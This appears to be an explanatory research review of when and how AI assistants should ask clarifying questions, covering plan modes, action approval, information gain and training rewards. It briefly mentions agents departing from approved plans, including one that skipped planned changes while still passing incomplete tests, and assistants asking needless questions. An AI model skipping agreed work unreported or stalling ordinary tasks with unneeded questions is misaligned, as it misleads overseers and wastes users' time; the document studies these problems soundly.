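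The exact interval between reviews matters little unless they are very frequent. For the report's 20 sub-tasks, a single review at the end takes 8 minutes on average, including the time to redo work. Adding a review in the middle reduces the average to 7 minutes, and reviewing after every sub-task raises it to 40.

The formula rests on several assumptions, and some of them suit computers better than assistants:

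- The reviewer finds every error. A crashed machine is hard to miss, but a wrong revenue figure is not.
- The assistant can keep whatever it did before the error. If it has to redo everything since the last review, the best interval falls to about eight sub-tasks.
- A minute of the assistant's time is worth as much as a minute of the manager's. If it is worth a tenth as much, the interval rises to about 36 sub-tasks, and the report needs no review in the middle.
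- *c* covers only the fixed part of a review, such as getting back into the subject. Reading time that grows with the amount of work doesn't change the best interval.
- The error rate is constant. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, note that when failures are most frequent at the start, equal intervals are no longer best and the gaps should grow.

The last point matters because an assistant that misreads a request goes wrong from the first sub-task. This is a reason to check with the user once very early, then work for longer stretches without interruption.

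### Questions first, and plan modes

The early check can be a question or a written plan, and the "plan modes" of current coding agents combine the two. In a plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes a plan, which the user approves before the agent changes anything.

OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends Codex's plan mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe, and suggests asking Codex to interview the user about a rough idea. Baumann (2026), in *plan mode*, describes a change to the mode's instructions that makes Codex search the files at least once before its first question. The instructions also forbid questions that the files can answer. Cursor's *Plan Mode* instead lists clarifying questions before research. Searching first seems better for the quarterly report, since the last four reports might show which quarter the user means and would at least make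 the question more precise.

Cursor also advises users who get the wrong result to undo the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again, which is often faster than fixing the work through further messages. A manager who received charts for the wrong quarter would correct the months in the plan instead of asking for new charts one at a time.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can change the plan in a text editor, send it back, or approve it and then review each edit. The first option listed is to approve the plan and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Users who pick that option may not check anything else before the work is finished.

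Auto mode is also now the default for interactive sessions, and it "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions". The agent still asks questions if the user's prompt explicitly relies on them, so a user who wants questions or a plan first has to say so.

### Approving a written plan

A plan shows the user things that the assistant might not have thought to ask about, but people skim plans. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners, and six described skimming plans or passing them through. Five had accepted plans that they didn't fully understand. One said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes later, and another had got used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

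The researchers then built a tool that shows a plan's assumptions with the evidence for each and lets the user comment on any part. Sixteen developers each planned two features for a bookmark manager, one with this tool and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code (running Sonnet 5) or Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol).

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
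| Requests and comments | 54 | 83 |
| …on how the software should behave | 7 | 15 |
| …on tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Accepted requests that the agent later carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

With Waypoint, the developers felt more in control and more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did not score significantly better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. This is a reason for some caution, since Felder and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a plausible plan increased misplaced trust.

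When agents carried out the 32 plans, every result passed every test, as did the results of 16 runs without a plan. The researchers had chosen features with clear requirements that left little to misread, so the study can't show how much plan approval helps with a request like the manager's. The tests were also incomplete. One result passed even though the agent had skipped the web and mobile changes in its plan.

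The plans did draw out wishes that the original descriptions didn't contain, such as keeping deleted bookmarks for 30 days. This may be the best argument for showing a plan to someone who hasn't fully decided what they want.

By the rule for asking, an 8.2-minute review of the plan for a 60-minute job is worthwhile when the risk of misreading is above 14%, and an 18-minute review is worthwhile when it is above 30%. The report's risk is 25%, so the shorter review is worthwhile and the longer one isn't, at least for preventing misreadings. The measured times may be too long for the report, though, because they include the agent's own revisions and a plan for the report could be much shorter than a plan for new software. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) suggests starting the plan with the decisions the user is most likely to change and putting the mechanical work at the end.

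Someone still has to check the result, because agents often depart from their plans. Oota and colleagues found this, and *From Plan to Action* (2026) found the same in 21,120 runs of programming agents.

### Showing an early sample

Some preferences are too obvious or too vague to write down, but people recognise them on sight. To find these preferences, Anthropic recommends quick prototypes, such as a page of invented data that lets the user react to a layout before the agent changes the real program.

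For the report, the assistant could first fetch the revenue figures, calculate growth and draw one chart. These three sub-tasks take nine minutes. A manager who sees the chart end in September will probably notice if it should end in October, and may also realise that a twelve-month chart would be better. If the quarter is wrong, the assistant has lost nine minutes instead of an hour. Making a sample takes longer than asking a question, so it makes most sense when the user would struggle to answer the question.

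Samples and plans don't reveal every problem, because some appear only once the work is well under way. For those, the same guide suggests telling the agent to choose the conservative option, record the departure from the plan in a notes file, and continue. This suits choices that users can still reverse by the time they read the notes.

### Interrupting the user

An interruption at the best time for the assistant's work may come at a bad time for the manager. Gulati and colleagues cite two studies of interruptions that predate such assistants. Adamczyk and Bailey showed in 2004 that the outcome of a task depends on the point at which it is interrupted. Mark, Gudith and Klocke summarised the effect of interruptions as "More speed and stress" in the title of their 2008 paper.

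The 2 minutes lost to a question is therefore only an average. If the manager is concentrating on something else and the question takes up 10 minutes, asking is still worthwhile at a 25% risk of losing an hour. But it would be better to hold the question until the manager's meeting ends, which does little harm as long as *C* stays low.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Their most common reason for stepping in, also chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Developers who chose this reason were more likely to want a pause over ambiguous instructions (66%, against 40% of the others). The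 sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits, but their answers are consistent with checking the goal early and checking again before any serious action.

### Confirming just before an irreversible step

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. Two confirmations would have covered every action that mattered to anyone else, and the report job needs only one.

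The harness can enforce this. OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* describes a default setup in which the agent has no network access and can usually touch only its current workspace. A separate policy determines when it must stop and ask. In Claude Code, a user can set a rule that forces a prompt for a particular tool, even in auto mode. With such a rule on the email tool, the assistant could do the other 19 sub-tasks without interruption and would always stop to ask before the twentieth.

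Confirmation comes too late to save the work if the quarter is wrong, but it can still keep a wrong report from reaching the team, but only if the manager reads what they are approving. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. Of the developers who knew of a past security or privacy problem, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't.

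Developers who inspected the changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny, perhaps because they had something concrete to check. The prompt "Allow the email tool?" gives the manager nothing to check, whereas "Send the August to October report to these six people?", followed by their names, shows the two details that could be wrong, the dates and the recipients. Keeping prompts rare also helps. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to a warning each time it appears, so a manager who has had to approve each of the first 19 sub-tasks will probably approve the email without reading it.

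## Choosing the question and using the answer

A manager will probably answer one or two questions about a report, but not ten, so the assistant has to choose. One method ranks questions by expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the possible readings, and *p* is the probability of each. Entropy is 1 bit for two equally likely readings and zero for a certain one. To rank questions, the assistant does three things:

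1. It lists the plausible readings of the request and gives each a probability.
2. It predicts how the user would answer each question under each reading.
3. It calculates the entropy that would remain after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts the average from the current entropy.

Suppose the assistant gives the fiscal quarter a probability of 0.75 and the calendar quarter 0.25. It also gives a probability of 0.9 that "the team" means the manager's six direct reports and 0.1 that it means the forty people on the mailing list. If the two doubts are independent, the four possible readings have a total entropy of 1.28 bits. Asking about the quarter would leave only the 0.47 bits of doubt about the recipients. The assistant would therefore gain 0.81 bits by asking about the quarter, compared with 0.47 bits by asking about the recipients.

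If each reading of the request allows only one answer, the best yes-or-no question is the one that splits the probability most evenly. "The fiscal quarter, to your six direct reports?" would get a yes with probability 0.675, a gain of 0.91 bits. Asking about only the quarter or only the recipients would gain less, but the assistant couldn't tell from a "no" to the combined question which detail was wrong.

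### Bits and minutes

Information gain doesn't account for how much time a mistake would waste. A report on the wrong quarter wastes 60 minutes, so with a 0.25 chance of error, asking about the quarter is worth 15 minutes. Suppose an email to the wrong people wastes 300 minutes, because twenty people each spend 15 minutes on it. With a 0.1 chance of error, asking about the recipients is worth 30 minutes, twice as much as asking about the quarter, though it gains about half as much information. If the user were equally likely to want blue or green charts, asking about the colour would gain a full bit of information but save almost no time.

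In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands of the user. They tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best confidence thresholds they had tuned by hand for each task.

The more valuable question doesn't have to come first, since the recipients matter only once the email is ready to send.

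### Making a model compare possible solutions

A language model can write a clarifying question when told to, but Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, suspected that models are better at producing solutions than at judging questions. In their method, the model samples several candidate questions and a set of solutions that fit the request. The method then works out which answer each solution implies for each question, and asks the question whose answers split the solutions most evenly. With 20 solutions, a 10–10 split gives 1 bit of expected information and an 18–2 split gives 0.47. The user's answer becomes a new requirement, and the process can repeat.

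They first tried this on a guessing game in which a model had ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. The score ran from 0, if the right animal was missing from the model's final ten guesses, to 10, if it ranked first. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.2 with the method and 4.9 when it wrote a single question each time. GPT-4o mini scored 6.8 with the method and 5.5 with single questions, but it reached 6.6 when it wrote five questions and picked one itself, so most of its gain came from having several questions to choose from.

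The second test used programming problems, with four questions per problem. In one version, the user confirmed or rejected a proposed test of the program. In the other, the user supplied the correct output for a given input. The table shows the share of programs that passed the hidden tests of APPS, the harder of two benchmarks.

| Model | No questions | Confirm a test: model's own question | Confirm a test: best split | Supply an output: model's own question | Supply an output: best split |
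|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 63% | 75% | 75% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 60% | 69% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32% | 62% | 71% | 70% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 19% | 27% | 39% | 51% |

On the easier benchmark, HumanEval, choosing the best split made little difference for GPT-4o mini (83.8% against 83.5% when the user supplied outputs). Part of the improvement in the table came from catching ordinary bugs rather than learning what the user wanted, because the method throws out programs that fail the confirmed tests. The simulated user was a correct program, so it never made a mistake. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

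The method counts every sampled solution equally. In the animal game, weighting them by the model's own probabilities instead lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 6.8 to 6.0, which suggests that those probabilities were a poor guide to what the other player had in mind. But for the report, equal weights would ignore evidence such as four earlier memos on fiscal quarters. They would also put the uncertainty about the quarter and about the recipients at 1 bit each. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave open how to tell whether a request is ambiguous and when to stop asking questions. The method also needs many model calls, 125 for each question in the animal game by their count.

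### Four ways to put a question

An open question, such as "What should the report cover?", allows an answer that the assistant hasn't thought of, like a rolling twelve months. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) recommends open questions for preferences that are hard to put into words. But an open question can easily be too vague. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, lists "Can you provide more details?" among common failures, because the question doesn't specify which details are missing. The benchmark's simulated user gave no useful reply to such questions, though a real manager might.

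Questions are easier to answer when they offer options. In a user study, *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) compared multiple-choice questions with questions that asked people to give the correct output for an input. People answered the multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately and about as fast. This difference in accuracy matters for the programming results above, where supplying an output worked best because the simulated user was always right. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, found that agents sometimes asked which colour or seating section the user wanted without listing the choices visible on the screen. In the quarter example, "August to October, July to September, or something else?" is easy to answer and still lets the user choose the twelve months.

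The assistant can also state an assumption and carry on. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), said that trivial questions "may be better if stated as an assumption that the user can correct". Some experimental evidence supports this. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that estimates the benefit of asking now and the benefit of acting first and being corrected later. When users could correct its answers, the agent often concluded that a question would add nothing.

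An agent may not ask about every detail it has listed as an assumption. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested agents that turn written engineering briefs into designs. Letting them ask questions corrected all six remaining misreadings but also produced 45 questions about briefs that had no gaps. Allowing questions only about details the agent had labelled as assumed removed the needless questions but lost three correct results, because the agent didn't ask about some of those details. Showing the manager the whole list would avoid that problem.

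Asking several questions in one message interrupts the manager once instead of several times. The evidence for combining questions this way is thin. The graders in *LHAW* counted combined questions as a fault, but they did not measure the burden on a real user. In a study with real users, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that people with a specially trained assistant answered fewer questions, wrote longer answers and got better results. This supports asking a few questions that draw full answers rather than a long list.

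A question of any form helps only if the assistant is missing information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question in every task. In one large group of information tasks, the completion rate fell from 58% to 55%, which could be due to chance, while the average number of steps rose from 37 to 50.

### Noticing, asking and using the answer

An agent can fail at three stages, by not noticing that something is missing, asking the wrong question, or making poor use of the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured each stage separately on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each bug report as a short summary without the important details. It also played the user, who had the full report and knew which files needed changing.

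The researchers tested whether agents noticed the gaps by giving them either a full report or a summary, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt allowed questions, the moderate one told the agent to check for gaps first, and the strong one said that success depended on having all the details. An agent was correct if it asked about a summary or didn't ask about a full report, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

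| Model | Correct, neutral | Correct, moderate | Correct, strong | Summaries with no question, strong | Full reports with a question, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% | 6% | 93% |
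| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Encouraging models to ask questions mostly changed how often they asked, and did little to help them tell summaries from full reports. Llama asked about nearly everything and Qwen about nothing. The test should have been easy, since the summaries were far shorter and vaguer. However, the researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent got no credit for asking about a gap it found later.

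In the other two tests, the prompt told agents that details were missing and required them to ask questions, with at most three exchanges. To estimate how much the agents learned, the researchers converted the text from before and after the exchange into numerical vectors and measured the distance between them. Qwen had the highest value, 0.179, with an average of 6.0 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached almost the same value, 0.171, with 4.0 questions, because it read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Llama reached 0.101 with 2.6 questions, many of them general, such as "Are there any existing workarounds?" DeepSeek often asked about technical details that the user didn't know.

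This measure is crude, since an irrelevant detail also changes the vector, and learning more didn't always mean fixing more bugs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 scored almost the same (0.136 and 0.135), yet Sonnet fixed 39.6% of the bugs and Haiku 26.8%. Sonnet is also the better programmer, so a fairer test of how well a model uses answers compares its result with its own result on full reports. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku both recovered up to 80% of their full-report results, Sonnet 4 61%, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%.

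All six models fixed significantly more bugs when they asked than when they worked from the summary alone, by as much as 74%. But some made poor use of what they learned. Qwen fixed 47.6% of bugs when it didn't learn which files to change and only 40.2% when it did. It often searched the code for the files even after it received their names. The models chose when to ask for file names, so the bugs in the two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

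The evidence is mixed on whether asking helps less as models improve. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that it does, since by asking, Sonnet 4 came less close to its score with full information than the older Sonnet 3.5 did. But in the later *Ask or Assume?*, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well when made to ask first as it did with the full bug reports.

### Getting lost when details arrive late

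The assistant gets an answer after the request, and often after it has made a first attempt at the work. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this timing matters in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The tasks were programming, database queries, calls to software tools, school mathematics, table captions and summaries. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with fifteen models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

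Average performance was 39% lower than when models received the full instruction in one message. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces at once. Models also became much less consistent. The 90th percentile of their scores on each instruction fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled.

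Early guesses seem to be a large part of the problem. In the programming and mathematics tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. Later attempts kept parts of earlier ones, so even correct programs were 27% longer than programs written from a full instruction. In the report job, the assistant might draft a memo on July to September, then learn that the manager wants August to October. It might change the title and charts but leave in a sentence about July's sales.

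Several simple remedies did little. Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask, raised its average score by about one point. Reducing the randomness of its output to the minimum still left a gap of about 30 points between good and bad runs. Restating the instructions helped more, as these average scores on four of the tasks show:

| How the model got the instructions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
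|---|---|---|
| Full instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The model did much worse with the final restatement than with all the pieces in one message, even though the restatement included every piece and a note that the model's earlier answers were wrong. This is probably because the wrong answers were still in the prompt. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start a new conversation with all their requirements in one instruction. An assistant could do this itself after the manager answers, and a builder could make it a rule.

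*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes more of the loss to communication. The simulated users rarely objected to a wrong assumption, so a model could treat the lack of objection as agreement. Rewriting the user's messages to make the intention explicit recovered much of the loss. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) instead trained small models to respond to a request revealed gradually as they would to a complete one. The models reached 92% to 100% of their performance when given the whole request in a single message.

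### When the user changes the goal

Users also correct what they said earlier and move on to new tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested nine newer models on conversations with three kinds of change. The user could reveal a detail late, correct a detail, or switch from one task to a related one. By the end of every conversation, the user wanted exactly what the original benchmark problem asked for, so its answer key still applied. The table shows the results for GPT 5.5, with each kind of change made twice.

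| Conversation | Mathematics | Database queries | Document search | Bug repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details revealed late | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details corrected | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Late details and corrections lowered GPT 5.5's mathematics score by only two or three points, so newer models may have partly overcome the problem that Laban and colleagues found. The two studies split their tasks differently, though, and late details still lowered document-search scores a lot. The bug-repair column covers only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored zero on bug repair with all three changes. The researchers attribute such collapses to agents using up their limit of 100 tool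 calls per turn, mostly on searching the code.

Accuracy fell because the user made more changes, not because the conversation was longer. GPT 5.1 solved 87.0% of the mathematics problems in four turns with one late detail, one correction and one switch, and 87.5% when three repeated messages extended the conversation to seven turns. With two changes of each kind in seven turns, it solved 82.0%. When the researchers asked it after each turn what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two late details and 96% after two corrections, but only 82% after two switches.

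Restating the goal helped again. With two task switches, GPT 5.5's score on database queries rose from 65% to 75% when every message included a correct summary of what the user now wanted, compared with 80% for a single message. Telling the model to list the relevant conditions itself helped less. Training on such conversations raised the mathematics score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 64% to 76%.

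For the report, the assistant should update the task contract, its written record of what the manager wants, after each answer. It should drop any value the manager has replaced and start the affected work in a fresh prompt. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the correct summaries. An assistant could write its own misreading into the contract, so the manager should see the contract before work begins.

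## Training an assistant to ask when it should

Ordinary training may explain why many of the models in the experiments above guessed when they should have asked. Suppose training gives 1 point for the right quarterly report and 0 for a wrong one. If the manager means the fiscal quarter with probability 0.75, guessing "fiscal" earns 0.75 points on average. Asking earns nothing if nobody answers. If the manager does answer, the model can write the right report and earn 1 point, minus any penalty for asking. So training can reward asking over guessing only if it includes the user's reply.

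### Why models learn to guess

In preference training, raters choose between single responses to the same message. A rater who compares a finished report with the question "Fiscal or calendar year?" sees neither the user's answer nor the better report it would have led to. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, conjectured that raters therefore undervalue questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculated the same.

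The other kind is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and bug fixes. These tasks usually specify everything and involve no user, so asking a question only wastes the attempt.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones in UltraFeedback, a synthetic set of preference data. In the same study, the longer Mistral 7B was trained on these preferences, the less its clarifying questions coincided with those that people had asked in the same conversations (a correlation of −0.78). Replacing human raters with language models may not help, since *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that language-model judges scored replies covering several answers above replies that asked for clarification.

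However, preference training didn't make Mistral's clarifying questions rarer. They appeared in 0.5% of its messages before the training and 0.9% after, compared with 3.1% for people. The model rarely asked them even before the training, so preference training can't fully explain why it asks so few. The UltraFeedback count also includes questions that don't seek clarification, such as "Would you like another example?"

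There is less evidence about task rewards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* reports that ordinary reasoning agents asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. We would expect this of models trained to solve problems alone, but longer reasoning might also resolve some doubts or make a model more confident in a guess.

Adding a simulated user to the training isn't enough either. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) started with a model that never asked questions and rewarded it only for right answers. After training, it asked for clarification on just 9% of ambiguous questions. A model that almost never asks has few chances to learn that asking leads to more right answers.

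### Judging a reply by what happens next

The most direct remedy is to let the conversation continue before scoring the reply. Zhang and colleagues did this with factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have several acceptable answers:

1. The model proposes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users, one for each answer that human annotators had given, reply to each clarifying question.
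3. The model answers each user. A clarifying question scores the share of users who get the answer they expected, and the direct answer scores the share of users it satisfies.
4. Training favours the reply with the higher score. The direct answer wins ties, which discourages needless questions.

They trained three small models and tested them on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The table gives each model's F1 score, which is higher when the model gives more of the answers users expected and fewer wrong ones.

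| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| …then on scores for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| …then on later turns instead | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Later turns were clearly the better guide to which question to ask. But scoring each reply on its own with an existing reward model helped Llama 2 and did little harm to Llama 3.

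The models that could choose whether to ask did much worse than those that always asked, and they weren't good at choosing. The Llama 2 version asked 56% of the time, and its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. Always asking raised scores even on unambiguous questions, possibly because the simulated user knew the expected answer. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies may still have given hints.

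Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. They score a whole conversation as

*S* − min(λ*N*, 1) + *J*

where *S* is success at the task, *N* is the amount of text the user has to read and write, λ sets the charge for it, and *J* is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1. To score a single reply, they simulate several continuations with a language model playing the user, and average the results. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computing cost.

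They trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model untrained, and with the untrained model prompted to ask questions. These are the results with simulated users for the version trained on fresh conversations as it learned:

| Task | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to the target text) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code (share passing tests) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
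| Mathematics (share correct) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

In one study, 201 people each wrote documents with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People spent 10.4% less time with it than with the untrained model and 15.6% less than with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. Good questions can evidently save users time overall.

CollabLLM didn't become much better at telling when it needed to ask, though. On a separate set of questions about short texts, training made it ask for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

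### Rewarding replies that reduce uncertainty

Simulating the rest of a long job for every possible question would be expensive. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward the question as soon as the user answers it:

*R* = (1/*L*) × [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)]

*G* is the user's true goal written out as text, *L* is its length in tokens, *x* is the record of the task so far, *Q* is the question and *A* is the answer. The reward is positive if the question and answer make a language model more likely to predict the true goal, and negative if they make it less likely. Asking nothing earns zero.

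The researchers used this reward to train a small helper, Qwen3-1.7B, which read another agent's record after each tool call and could ask the user a question. The training data came from 500 runs of simulated retail customer service. They tested the helper on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the main agent, the averages for the two kinds of task were:

| Helper | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
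|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Rewarded by a language model for question quality | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Rewarded for the goal's probability after the answer | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Rewarded for information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The last two rows show that without the subtraction, a question earns a high reward whenever the goal was already obvious, even if the answer adds nothing.

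The gain is small, though the agent completed only 18% of tasks even when it had the full goal from the start. In a separate test of different question limits, success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. The trained helper raised the average across five main agents, including DeepSeek-V3.2, from 23.6% to 27.3%. Like other measures of information gain, the reward does not account for how serious a mistake would be.

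### Separating when to ask from how to ask

CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues published in September 2026, also rewards informative answers but adds a separate reward for asking at the right time. The points for one attempt are

*F* + 0.3 × *I* + *B*

*F* measures how well the final answer matches the right one, from 0 to 1. *I* is the information gained from the user's reply:

*I* = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without it)

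These probabilities come from a fixed reference model. Each question has its own *I*, limited to between −0.5 and 2. *B* is +0.3 for asking about a request that the training data labels as ambiguous, −0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one, and 0 for answering a clear request directly.

Suppose the manager wants the calendar quarter. The reference model gives the right report a probability of 0.25 before the manager's reply and 0.95 after it. *I* is then ln(0.95/0.25), or 1.34, which earns 0.40 points. Suppose also that a report is either right (*F* = 1) or wrong (*F* = 0).

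| Request | What the assistant does | *F* | 0.3 × *I* | *B* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Asks which quarter, writes the right report | 1 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 1.70 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses right | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguous | Asks for "more details", learns nothing, guesses wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 |
| Clear | Writes the right report | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
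| Clear | Asks needlessly, writes the right report | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.70 |

If the manager had wanted the fiscal quarter, the same question would have earned only 0.07 points for information, because the reference model already expected that answer. Training applies the information points to the question itself and compares them with the points for other questions about the same request, so the totals only roughly indicate how strongly the model learns from each attempt.

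*B* also sets a threshold for asking. Asking raises *B* by 0.6 if the request is ambiguous and lowers it by 0.3 if the request is clear, so asking increases the expected value of *B* when *q*, the probability that the request is ambiguous, is above one third. If answering a clear request directly scored +0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would be one half. The asymmetry therefore encourages asking, and the other two rewards usually lower the threshold further.

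The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables, 16% of them ambiguous. One ambiguous question asks for a loss carried forward without specifying 2018 or 2019. GPT-4o played the user. The table shows results on 1,952 test questions. Each trained version comes from a single training run.

| Version | Answer score (*F*) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
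| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted always to ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| …then rewarded for *F* only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| …for *F* and *I* | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| …for *F* and *B* | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| …for all three (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

*B* accounts for most of the increase in asking, and *I* makes the questions more useful. When the model asked, its answers scored 0.768 on average with all three rewards and 0.700 without *I*.

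CIGAsk asked for clarification on about 26% of clear questions. If only 16% of the test questions were ambiguous, about three in five of its clarifying questions were unnecessary. The same method applied to Gemma-2-9B asked on 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774, so the reward doesn't inherently cause over-asking.

Using a fixed reference model to score the questions was important. When the model in training scored its own questions, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous questions. Deng and colleagues let their helper score its own questions and it still improved, so whether self-scoring causes problems may depend on the rest of the method.

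CIGAsk needs a label for every training request, but the labels don't reflect how much a wrong guess would matter. A request gets the same *B* whether the doubt is about the months or the colour of a chart. To train an assistant to ask based on the value of information, a developer could label a request as ambiguous only when a wrong guess would be worse for the user than being asked a question.

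### Learning to help without being told the goal

The methods so far train a model to ask questions in words. In an assistance game, the assistant shares the user's reward but can't see the goal, and asking is only one way to increase that reward.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant in a Minecraft game where the user builds a house from a plan that only the user can see. Each correct block earns the pair a point, and each wrong block loses them one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, so the assistant can't list them and update a probability for each.

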